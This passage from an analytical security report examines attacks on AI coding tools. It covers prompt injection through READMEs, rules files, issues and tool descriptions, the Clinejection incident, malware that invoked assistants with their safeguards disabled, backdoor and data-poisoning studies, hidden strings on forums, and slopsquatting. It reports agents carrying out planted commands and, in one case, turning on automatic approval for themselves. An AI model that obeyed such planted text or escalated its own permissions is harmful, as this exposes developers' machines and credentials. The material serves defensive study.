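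The simplest explanation for what attackers do now is that it takes little effort. Copying a comment takes seconds, and an attacker loses little by adding one even when unsure whether the target uses an AI scanner. Optimising a string takes the skill to run the search and hours on an expensive processor. Sun and colleagues' results are also for vulnerable functions, so they don't show whether such a string could hide malware from a package scanner.

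But the known cases would look much the same even if a few attackers did use optimised strings. Talos's category covers only malware that contains instructions in natural language, so a meaningless string wouldn't count. Fetterman argues that text aimed at AI must be in plain text and is therefore always detectable. The argument is good for sentences, because a scanner can look for a passage addressed to an AI model, as Koi's did. An optimised string contains no such passage, and an analyst might also miss it among the random-looking names in disguised malware.

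Later attackers could also need less effort. If optimised strings transferred to package scanners as they did to other bug detectors, one skilled attacker could prepare a string for many others to use. The publication of Shai-Hulud's source code shows that at least one group is willing to share its tools.

Attackers don't need gradients to improve on a fixed comment, either. Alexopoulos and colleagues reversed nearly all the correct rejections in their experiments by having a language model revise plain descriptions. An attacker could try the same method on a package scanner that returns its reasons, so it is a more likely next step than gradient search. For now, attackers may not need to do even that, since an unaltered payload from May could still get through npm's scan in September.

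## How can text in a repository take control of a coding assistant?

Deceiving a coding agent can do more harm than getting a wrong verdict from a bug detector, because an agent runs commands and changes files. An outside attacker can get the agent to do this by leaving text in a project, if the model treats the text as a request and the software around the model lets it act.

### From a sentence to a command

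Suppose a developer downloads the file library and asks a coding agent to add a feature. The language model inside the agent can't open files or run programs. It only produces text, and the agent's software turns some of that text into actions, in a loop:

1. The software sends the model one long text, which contains the vendor's instructions, the developer's request and a list of available tools.
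2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to read the project's README.
3. The software reads the file and adds its contents to the long text.
4. The model reads the whole text again and produces the next tool call, until the task is finished.

Suppose an attacker has added a sentence to the README asking anyone who works on the project to first send a file of passwords to an outside server. In step 3, this sentence ends up in the same text as the developer's request. The software may label it as file contents, but the label is also text. Training can teach a model to give labelled material less authority, but nothing guarantees that the model will do so.

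A coding assistant can't ignore every instruction in a file, because a README often explains how to build the project or run its tests, and a useful assistant follows those steps. If the model treats an attacker's sentence as another such step, its next tool call contains the attacker's command, and the assistant's software runs it under the developer's account.

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Engineers fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Maloyan and Namiot point out that language models have no equivalent fix, because their usefulness depends on following instructions in ordinary language.

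### Where the text can come from

Maloyan and Namiot sort the attacks by how the text reaches the agent. The main routes are:

| Route | Who can plant the text | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file, which holds standing instructions for the agent | The author of a project or template that the developer copies | At the start of a task |
| Code comment, README or package description | A contributor or the author of a dependency | While exploring the project |
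| Issue or pull request | Often anyone with an account on the hosting site | When someone asks it to sort, review or fix the item |
| Web page | The owner of the page, or someone who has broken into it | While looking up documentation |
| Tool description | The publisher of an add-on tool | When the software lists the available tools |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Each tool comes with a short description that helps the model decide when to use it. A tool's publisher can put a hidden request in this description that may affect the model even if the developer never uses the tool. A publisher can also offer a harmless tool, wait for developers to approve it and then change what it does.

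These routes need different amounts of access. Maloyan and Namiot consider an attacker who can only post content, one who can also publish tools, and one who can do both and intercept network traffic. Posting an issue on a public project is free, so the first attacker is the most common one to plan for.

### What the agent is allowed to do

For one planted request, the chance of harm is roughly

P(harm) = P(model follows the request) × P(software carries it out, if the model does).

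Suppose a model follows a planted request 10% of the time. If the software runs every command without asking, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. If the developer must approve each command and rejects 90% of the malicious ones, it succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that can't run commands or contact outside servers can't carry out the request, even when its model makes the same mistake.

An agent's permissions also limit the damage a successful attack can do. An agent that can read only one project can leak little else. One that runs with all of a developer's permissions may reach cloud passwords, other projects and the keys for publishing packages.

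Some agents have been able to extend their own permissions. Maloyan and Namiot describe a 2025 flaw in Copilot that let text planted in an issue or comment lead the agent to change the editor's settings file and turn on automatic approval. Every later command would then run without confirmation. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn the setting on.

Approval rules can also have gaps. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025), AWS, Amazon's cloud business, acknowledged prompt injection problems in two of its assistants. Both could run some common commands, including file searches, without asking for approval. The attack required an open chat session and a malicious file that the assistant deliberately accessed. Invisible characters could sometimes disguise the commands.

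A later flaw in the Amazon Q plugins could be exploited even if the model ignored every planted instruction. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), opening a malicious project could automatically run commands from its configuration files once the user had told the editor to trust the project. SC Media reports that these commands could have stolen cloud credentials, and that the security company Wiz saw fake coding tests and malicious pull requests as possible ways to deliver such a project. AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April and released a patch on 12 May.

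### An experiment with planted rules files

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested attacks through rules files on Cursor and on GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code. They set both to run commands without user approval, because many developers use that setting to save time.

In each trial, a program opened a small open-source project, added a rules file with one planted request and prompted the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules. It then recorded the commands the agent ran, with a three-minute limit on each response. The 314 requests covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real intruders use. Most requests described an action in neutral technical language and left the agent to work out the command.

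The researchers tested Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses a model by itself, on five projects. On one of these, a TypeScript project, they also tested Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both editors. This gave nine sets of 314 trials, or 2,826 trials.

A trial counted as a success if the agent ran a command that matched the planted request, even if the command didn't achieve its purpose. A program compared the two and required only a fifth of the expected command to match. Because this standard was loose, two researchers checked 339 trials by hand. They found that the program had identified successes with 99.1% accuracy, and that the agent had carried out the whole action in 89.6% of the successful attacks.

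Cursor's Auto mode followed between 66.9% and 84.1% of the requests, depending on the project. On the TypeScript project, the rate was 83.4% in Auto mode and 69.1% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper gives two figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro on that project, 76.8% and 73.9%. The rates were lower in Copilot, at 52.2% for Claude and 41.1% for Gemini.

The same model's rate differed between the two editors, by 17 percentage points for Claude 4 Sonnet and by more than 30 for Gemini. These differences are too large to attribute to chance with 314 requests in each set. The vendor's instructions to the model, the way the editor presents files and the tools it offers could all contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

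The next table gives the rates for each type of action in Cursor's Auto mode, averaged over the five projects. Some requests belong to more than one type.

| Type of action | Requests per project | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining a first foothold | 3 | 93.3% |
| Looking around the system | 56 | 91.1% |
| Damaging or disrupting the system | 20 | 83.0% |
| Communicating with an outside controller | 17 | 80.0% |
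| Collecting data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Running the attacker's code | 30 | 75.3% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 38 | 71.5% |
| Finding passwords and keys | 39 | 68.2% |
| Avoiding security tools | 113 | 67.6% |
| Keeping access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
| Sending data out | 9 | 55.6% |

Actions that resemble ordinary development, such as listing a machine's settings, were among the most successful. They do little damage by themselves, so a high average doesn't mean that most trials would have ended in theft. The rate for sending data out is based on only nine requests, and the number of successes ranged from two on one project to seven on two others.

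An agent can also improve on the attacker's request. When the planted instruction was to search for cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to users' home folders and listed what it found. With ordinary malware, the attacker would have to plan for each of these steps.

Most of the failed attacks failed because the agent ran no commands or only ordinary development commands. Copilot with Gemini ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of its trials. In one Cursor trial, Gemini warned that the requested change was sensitive and asked the developer to review the commands before they ran. Such a warning is useful only if the software waits for an answer.

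To see what made the attack work, the researchers varied 20 of the requests that collected data. Changing the developer's own instruction made little difference, and between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded each time. The wording of the planted text mattered much more. Only one attack succeeded with one weaker framing, and none did with another. A test with a single unsuccessful wording could therefore make an agent look safe when it isn't.

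The attack still worked when the agent's direct access to the command line was turned off. Liu and colleagues changed the planted text so that the agent would write the commands into the project's own source code, and 277 of 314 trials produced code with the malicious content. Such code runs the next time the developer starts the program, and developers are seldom as careful about doing that as they are about running an unfamiliar command.

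The 84% figure may not hold for coding agents in general. Rules files are an easy route for an attacker because the software is designed to treat them as instructions. The same request in an issue or a code comment, which this experiment didn't test, might succeed less often. The editors and models also date from mid-2025, and vendors have since replaced them. However, the planted requests used simple wording, and nobody revised them after a failure, so a determined attacker could have done better against the same software.

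### Checking the published claims about defences

Maloyan and Namiot's review is a useful overview of the routes, but some of its numbers don't match the studies it cites. For the experiment by Liu and colleagues, it gives success rates of 84% for sending data out and 41% for keeping access. Liu and colleagues reported 55.6% and 62.7% for these actions. The 84% and 41% figures are the highest and lowest rates across projects, editors and models.

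The review also lists how often attackers got past six filters meant to detect prompt injection. It attributes these figures to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers. That paper's results contradict the review's figures for two of the six filters, and it didn't test two others.

| Filter | Attack success according to Maloyan and Namiot | Attack success according to Nasr and colleagues |
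|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 93% | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | 91% | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | 89% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 78% | Over 90% |
| TaskTracker | 85% | Not tested |
| Instruction detection | 82% | Not tested |

The errors go in both directions, so they don't overturn the review's general conclusion that filters fail against attackers who adapt, but they make the review a poor source for ranking products.

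For two other defences, the review repeats success rates measured with weak attacks. It says that StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, keeps attack success below 2%. Maloyan and Namiot note in another passage that this figure applies only to attacks that nobody had optimised. Nasr and colleagues trained a program to write better attacks, and it defeated StruQ in every case they tried. The review also says that the SecAlign training method reduces attack success to 2%. Meta SecAlign, a model based on the same approach, had a reported rate of 2% against a fixed set of attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%.

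None of these results measure coding agents directly. Several of the tests used simulated office tasks, such as managing calendars and messages, and attackers trying to get past filters could use the filter's confidence score to improve their next attempt. Someone who plants a sentence in a README normally gets no such feedback. But an attack competition with more than 500 participants and limited feedback still produced successful attacks in every setting the study tested.

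### Agents that work for strangers

A developer using a coding assistant chooses which projects to open and can stop a suspicious command. Many projects also run agents on their build servers, which automatically test, sort and publish code. An outsider can start one of these agents just by opening an issue or a pull request, possibly with no one watching. The server may also hold the credentials for publishing new versions.

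An outsider can try repeatedly, too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each issue had a 5% chance of success, an attacker who opened 20 would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A project might notice 20 strange issues, but perhaps only after the agent had read them.

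The best-documented case involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an automatic job on GitHub in which Claude read and replied to each new issue. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start this job, and Claude could run shell commands. The job inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes testing the flaw on a copy of the project. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than those in Liu and colleagues' experiment, ran his planted command in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. Maloyan and Namiot give Claude Code the lowest risk rating of five coding assistants, partly because it asks for confirmation before it uses tools. Cline's job ran Claude Code with those tools already approved, so that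 safeguard didn't apply.

An attacker who controlled the agent's job could steal publishing credentials, even though the job had none of its own. The job could read the project and write to issues, but it couldn't change the source code. However, it shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the job that published a new test version every night. The attacker could replace files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them and then steal that job's credentials. Khan found that those credentials could also publish ordinary releases.

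Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and received no answer. After he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but the team deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. This version also installed OpenClaw, the agent whose skill marketplace was discussed earlier. Rizwan says the release was available for about eight hours and contained no malicious code.

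LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one developer or build server can download a package several times. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service.

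Prompt injection probably caused this breach, although the evidence that the attacker used the flaw is less direct than the evidence that it existed. Khan saw signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, before he published his findings. He called the issue-reading job the most obvious way in, but said at the time that the actual route was unclear. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he announced it and used the injection to steal the credentials. Cline confirmed the vulnerability and the use of the exposed token, but didn't trace the theft to a particular issue.

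### When malware uses an assistant that is already there

In other incidents, attackers broke in by conventional means and then tried to use an AI assistant on the victim's machine. The assistant receives the attacker's text as a direct request from a program running under the user's account, so separating documents from instructions wouldn't stop the attack.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes how, in July 2025, an attacker used a GitHub access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. An automatic process then included the code in version 1.84.0. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, says that the code was meant to call the Amazon Q command-line assistant. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025)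 adds that the code's commands were intended to delete users' files and cloud resources.

The code reached users but failed because of a syntax error, which AWS says prevented any change to customers' systems. The attacker was able to distribute a destructive request to an assistant, but we can't tell from this incident whether the assistant would have obeyed.

The malware in Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects, did run. Kurmi (2025) dates the first malicious versions to the evening of 26 August 2025 and says they stayed on npm for just over five hours. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). The malware looked for access tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories.

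It also tried to start Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q assistant on the victim's machine to help with the search. Snyk reports that it used options that switched off their safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with Maloyan and Namiot's claim that Claude Code has no option for automatic approval. Briefly's *NPM Ecosystem Suffers Two AI-Enabled Credential Stealing Supply Chain Attacks* quotes researchers who said that the AI step worked in hundreds of cases and that the providers' safeguards sometimes intervened. This summary is second-hand and doesn't include the total number of attempts, so the success rate is unclear.

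In the original breach, according to Nx's post-mortem, the attackers stole Nx's npm token through a flaw in an automatic check of pull-request titles. Socket explains that the check inserted each title into a shell command, so a specially written title could run as code, and that the job running the check had permission to change the repository. This breach did not involve prompt injection.

Nx made a mistake similar to Cline's, since both projects passed a stranger's title to something that could run commands. But Nx's flaw was in an ordinary shell script, which has fixed rules for separating commands from data, so engineers can make the script treat the title as data and test that it does. Even so, GitHub Security Lab found that Nx's first repair left the faulty check on two older branches, where an outsider could still trigger it. In Cline's case, no way of quoting the title would have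 guaranteed that the model ignored a request inside it. Cline instead removed the job and said that any replacement would have no shell access.

TrapDoor, a campaign that began in May 2026, is harder to connect with either kind of attack. The Hacker News (2026) describes more than 34 malicious packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io (Rust's main registry), aimed at developers who work on cryptocurrency and AI. Several of the npm packages shared a script that searched for credentials and checked whether AWS and GitHub tokens still worked. Ordinary malware can do both without an AI assistant, so these thefts are not evidence of prompt injection, even when the victims were AI developers.

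## How can attackers influence the code and packages an assistant suggests?

An attacker can harm a project by getting its coding assistant to suggest vulnerable code or a malicious package that a developer then accepts, even if the assistant never runs a command. Attackers can try to do this by planting material in the model's training data or in sources the assistant looks up while it works. Models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register malicious packages under those names.

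### Triggers, payloads and poisoning rates

An attacker who poisons training data usually wants to plant a backdoor. The model then behaves normally in tests and for most users, but a pattern called the trigger activates the backdoor, and the behaviour that follows is called the payload. The poisoning rate is the attacker's share of the training examples.

Suppose a completion tool learns from 10,000 functions that open a file for a website's visitor, and 9,500 of them check the file's name first. Of the 10,000, 20 use a rare way of writing a loop, and 19 of those include the check. An attacker then publishes 100 more functions that use the rare loop and leave out the check. If the tool's makers collect all 100, the poisoning rate is 100 / 10,100, or about 1%.

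Suppose also that the tool simply reproduces the proportions in its training data. In a project without the rare loop, it still leaves out the check 5% of the time, as it did before the attack. In a project with the rare loop, it leaves out the check

(1 + 100) / (20 + 100) ≈ 84%

of the time. If the loop had been common, the attack would have failed. With the loop in 2,000 of the original functions, 100 of them unchecked, the rate would be only (100 + 100) / (2,000 + 100), or 9.5%. Real models don't count examples like this, but they also learn a rare trigger more easily than a common one.

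The attacker also needs the trigger to appear when the model is in use. This is easy with a bug detector, because the attacker writes the code being checked. With a completion tool, the victim writes most of the code, so the attacker has to pick a trigger that the victim is likely to use. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* describes triggers that occur in the prompts of one group of users, so only that group receives the unsafe suggestions.

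Schuster and colleagues demonstrated poisoning of code completion in *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), and Aghakhani and colleagues followed with TrojanPuzzle. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) cites a later study in which corrupting 3% of the training data led models to write vulnerable code 41% of the time. Other researchers poisoned code search tools, in one case moving vulnerable code into the top 11% of search results by changing a single variable or function name.

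### Backdoors triggered by ordinary edits

Many early triggers were easy to remove. Some attackers added an odd fragment to variable names, which a defender can erase by renaming every variable in the training data. Others inserted code that never runs, which a static analyser can find and delete.

In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) instead edited working code in ways that don't change what it does. They listed 25 ways of writing common constructions, such as increasing a counter with `i += 1` rather than `i++`. In a large public collection of C code, `i++` appeared in 21% of examples and `i += 1` in 0.4%, so `i += 1` can serve as a trigger without looking strange. They assume an attacker who publishes poisoned code on public sites and has no access to the model or the company that trains it.

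They chose triggers that were rare in public code and that a model learned quickly in a short trial. The models were CodeBERT (125 million weights), CodeT5 (220 million) and StarCoder (3 billion). The table shows the attack success rate against CodeBERT, measured as the share of test examples with the trigger that produced the attacker's chosen output.

| Task | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
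|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a C function has a defect | 70.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing | 93.7% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Translating between Java and C# | 78.3% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| Repairing faulty code | 97.7% | 99.7% | 98.7% |

With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 92% to nearly 100% of cases against the two larger models. It also worked on a fifth task, describing code in words, with success rates of 90% to 99% across four languages. Poisoning barely changed scores on ordinary inputs, so a routine test would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. With 5% of the data poisoned, for example, CodeBERT's accuracy at finding defects fell from 63.6% to 63.1%.

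In defect detection, the payload was a label marking defective code as fine. This would let an attacker get a flaw past the detector without searching for a misleading string each time. Translation and repair are closer to a coding assistant's work because the model writes code. But none of the five tasks was code completion, and the largest model was far smaller than those in commercial assistants.

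The poisoned examples were hard to find. Ye and colleagues tried four automated defences, which look for training examples that produce unusual activity inside the model. With 10% of the data poisoned, the defences caught an average of 18% of the style-based examples for CodeT5 and 21% for StarCoder, compared with 52% to 66% of the examples from three older attacks. For StarCoder, they also flagged about 10% of the clean examples, so in a dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned, they would find 21 of the poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 88 clean ones.

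People did somewhat better, but they knew to look for poisoned code. Two groups of ten participants with computer science backgrounds voted on each example. By majority vote, the groups found 42% and 50% of the style-based poisoned examples, compared with 92% and 100% of those with inserted dead code. More than half of the examples they flagged in the style-based sets were clean.

A defender can remove the trigger by rewriting all the training data in one style, but only if this happens to standardise the construction the attacker used. In one test with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 89% of the time when the trigger was an unusual form of `for` loop. Rewriting those loops in another form cut the success rate to 7%. Standardising on `while` loops had almost no effect, and rewriting every `for` loop in the attacker's form raised the rate to 99%.

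### How many poisoned examples are enough?

The work needed to poison 1% of a dataset depends on the dataset's size. In the defect dataset, 1% is about 220 functions, which one person could publish. *The Stack*, a public collection used to train code models, draws on 30 million GitHub repositories, and 1% of those would be 300,000. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the data, the size of their training sets would protect large models.

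In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

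The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in the other it made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

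This result might carry over to code if no honest programmer ever writes the trigger. In the toy completion tool, the attacker's 100 functions would then be the only examples of the trigger, and adding clean data wouldn't dilute them. But a style-based trigger, such as the rare loop, also occurs in honest code. If the tool's makers collected ten times as much clean code, the loop would occur in 200 honest functions, 10 of which lack the check, and the rate of missing checks would fall from 84% to (10 + 100) / (200 + 100), or 37%. Ye and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real model. When 60% of the clean examples contained the trigger, the attack's average success rate fell below 50%. A backdoor with a natural-looking trigger may therefore need more poisoned examples as the dataset grows, but neither study tested this on code at a large scale.

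Souly and colleagues didn't try to make a model write vulnerable code. Vulnerable code is harder to learn than gibberish, because the model has to produce a working program with the right flaw in the right place. Anthropic itself limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The largest models tested were also much smaller than today's leading ones. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The result shows that a large dataset doesn't protect a model by itself, but 250 documents is not an estimate of what an attacker would need to corrupt a commercial coding assistant.

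These attacks require little access beyond the ability to publish text or code that a model's makers will collect, though the material may not survive their filtering. Researchers planted all the backdoors described here in models they had trained themselves, so these experiments don't show whether anyone has planted one in a product. A real backdoor could stay hidden for a long time because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

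### A correct answer with a hidden string

An attacker can target what an assistant reads while it works, without waiting for the model's next training run. Many assistants search the web when they lack the knowledge to answer a question. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called HACKODE, in which the attacker posts a correct answer on a programming forum and hides a meaningless string in one of its comments. The posted code is safe for a person to copy, but the string may cause an assistant that consults the answer to write the same code with a flaw.

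In one example, a developer asks about a graphics function that fills a list with numbers. The posted solution copies as many numbers as the list can hold. After reading it, the assistant writes code that copies one more, so the program writes past the end of the list.

The attacker controls only the posted solution. The assistant combines it with the developer's question and its own instructions, using a template that the attacker can't see. Write M for the model, T for the template, I for the instructions, Q for the question and R for the solution. The attacker looks for a string s such that

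M(T, I, Q, R with s inserted) contains the chosen flaw

for as many versions of T, I and Q as possible. The search uses gradients, as in the attacks on bug detectors. It first finds a string that works for one fixed combination, then revises it on three random combinations at a time until all three responses contain the flaw. The second stage pays off. On combinations that the search had not used, strings from both stages worked 58% of the time on average, compared with 32% for strings from the first stage alone.

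Zeng and colleagues tested 35 questions on Llama 2, Mistral, CodeLlama and StarChat2, open models with 7 to 15 billion weights. The attack succeeded for 77% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model, and 84% on average. The strings averaged 33 tokens, about 3% of the model's input. On Mistral, the attack succeeded for 80% of the questions when the strings were in comments, but only 11% when they were hidden in variable names. Sun and colleagues had similar difficulty with variable names.

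The 84% figure comes from the kinds of prompt used in the search, and the strings were less reliable on new kinds. Of the strings that had worked, 38% still worked on all five new combinations, and 84% worked on at least one. About half still worked on compressed versions of the same models, which companies often use to save money.

The last test used a complete assistant that looks up answers on Stack Overflow. To avoid spreading harmful material, the researchers had it search local pages containing their solutions instead. Zeng and colleagues report an average success rate of 76%, but the percentages match a count of only the strings that had already worked on each model (23 of 28 on Mistral and 23 of 33 on CodeLlama). Out of all 35 questions, the rate is 66% for both models. The test also skipped a difficult step for a real attacker, getting the post ranked highly enough for an assistant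 to find it.

HACKODE doesn't require access to the assistant, but its search needs the weights of the model inside it or of an open model on which that model is based. Zeng and colleagues left closed models for later work. They made their strings when 7-billion-weight models were a common choice, and current commercial assistants may respond differently. They also cite a 2024 news report about a cryptocurrency wallet as an example of an AI application causing a loss by relying on malicious outside information. The report is evidence that attackers have reached users this way, but not that anyone has used an optimised string to do it.

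### Misleading code and comments inside a project

The misleading material can also be in the developer's own project, because assistants automatically include nearby code in the prompt. *XOXO* (2025) describes an attacker who edits that code in ways that don't change its behaviour but can lead the assistant to suggest faulty code. Across the models tested, the attack made suggestions buggy in 84% of cases on average and vulnerable in 52%. The tests covered single Python functions, and the attacker had to reproduce the victim's context locally to find edits that worked. This is more realistic for a contributor to an open-source project than for an outsider targeting private code.

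Attackers can also steer a model with ordinary sentences, which require no such search. In a June 2026 study, Del Orbe and colleagues wrote comments and documentation that steered a model towards unsafe code, for instance by recommending an outdated method for the sake of compatibility. They compared neutral prompts with three kinds of misleading context. These were comments with direct instructions to use an unsafe method, comments with only subtle hints that security didn't matter (for example, because the code was a quick prototype), and examples of vulnerable code for the model to imitate.

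| Model | Neutral prompt | Direct comment | Subtle hint | Vulnerable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| CodeLlama | 12% | 20% | 0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 100% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The numbers are the shares of responses that contained the targeted vulnerability. The high rates for direct comments are not very surprising, because a model that follows a comment in a project is often doing what the developer wants. The subtle hints are a better test of whether a model can be misled without an order, and they worked much less often. Misleading text succeeded 62% of the time when it came just before the function the model had to write, and 23% of the time when it was at least 300 tokens away.

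Del Orbe and colleagues report that misleading context raised the average rate of vulnerable code almost elevenfold, from 3.5% to 37.4%. This average weights each model equally, although the two open models had 1,000 trials each, GPT-3.5-Turbo had 500 and GPT-4 had 300. If every trial counts equally, the rate rises about sixfold, from 5% to 31%.

The results for GPT-4 are especially uncertain. The model had 15 trials for each combination of flaw and prompt type, so one extra vulnerable response changes the rate for that combination by almost 7 percentage points. Even with all five flaws combined, a rate of 10% in 75 trials is compatible with a true rate from 5% to 19%. The published figures are also inconsistent. GPT-4's overall rate under attack is 40% in one table, but the rates by type of context average 33% and the rates by type of flaw average 26%. All three should match because the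 trials were split evenly.

These problems don't cast doubt on the basic effect, because GPT-4 wrote vulnerable code in most trials with direct comments and in none with neutral prompts. But the study tested model versions available in December 2024, so we can't infer from it how often the attack would succeed today. An attacker only needs to get a comment or documentation into something the assistant reads, such as a popular library. Attackers have already planted text for AI tools in real packages and projects, but in the known cases described in earlier sections, they aimed to mislead scanners or control agents. The experiments here all used prompts the researchers had written, so they don't show how often unsafe suggestions of this kind reach working software.

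### Package names that models invent

When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker asks models many programming questions, notes which nonexistent packages they recommend and publishes malware under those names, all without tampering with the models, their training data or their inputs.

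Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist by generating 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names, and 81% of those names were each unique to one model.

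In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. The next table shows, for each model, the share of recommended packages that didn't exist and the share of all responses that contained at least one such package.

| Model | Share of recommended packages | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
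| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by the first measure and the lowest by the second because it declined to answer or gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. All five models invented names more often for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 pattern.

By the first measure, which Spracklen and colleagues also used, commercial models have improved little. The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.6%, the same as Claude Haiku 4.5. The only open model tested, DeepSeek V3.2, did far better than the open models of 2024, but one model is too few to show that others have improved as much. The questions have been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make those models look better than they are. Churilov didn't test agents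 that look up packages before recommending them.

These rates are easy to overestimate. In Python, the name in a program's import line can differ from the name of the package that supplies it, so a correct line can seem to refer to a package that doesn't exist. Churilov counted many such lines as errors in earlier versions of the paper. After correcting this and checking each name against the live registries in November 2026, he lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

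### Have attackers registered invented names?

An attacker gains most from a package name that many models invent. Churilov found 104 invented names that all five models had recommended, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. More than half differed from a real package's name by a single character. An attacker can't register all of them, because registries reserve some names and reject others. When Churilov disclosed an earlier version of the list, PyPI's security team said outsiders could register 41 of the Python names, and Socket judged 12 of the 18 JavaScript names available.

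An attacker can register an available package name for free with only an email address. Churilov's search for names cost about $1,160 in model provider fees. He notes that neither registry reviews a first upload, although npm now automatically scans new packages before anyone can install them.

The chance that a response leads to harm is

P(harm) = P(response names a missing package) × P(an attacker has registered that name) × P(the developer installs it).

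If the first probability is 3%, the second is 1% and the third is 50%, about one response in 6,700 leads to harm. The first two figures are close to Churilov's measurements, but the third is invented. The calculation treats every registration as malicious, which overstates the risk. However, an attacker would choose the names that models recommend most often, which would raise the risk.

Of the 2,282 names that the models had invented, 25 (1.1%) belonged to registered packages about six months later. One of the 25 had contained malware, and npm had removed it. This case doesn't show whether the publisher knew that a model had invented the name, or whether an assistant led anyone to install the package. Two others were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the files in the remaining 22, so there may have been more malware among them.

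A mistake made it possible to test whether publishing invented package names attracts attackers. On 30 April 2026, the list of names that all five models had invented accidentally became public, while most of the other names stayed private. By November, someone had registered 1 of the 104 names on the public list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. The main comparison matched the public names with private ones that four of the five models had invented, and also found no effect. But registrations were so rare that the test could reliably have detected only a large increase, from about 1% to 10.5%.

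The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had previously been used for malware. On npm, 13 of these names belonged to harmless placeholders with which the registry had replaced the malware. The other ten were Python packages that PyPI had removed. The models may have learned these names while the packages were still available, rather than inventing them. If a registry lets someone reuse such a name, a new attacker could reach developers without finding out which names models invent.

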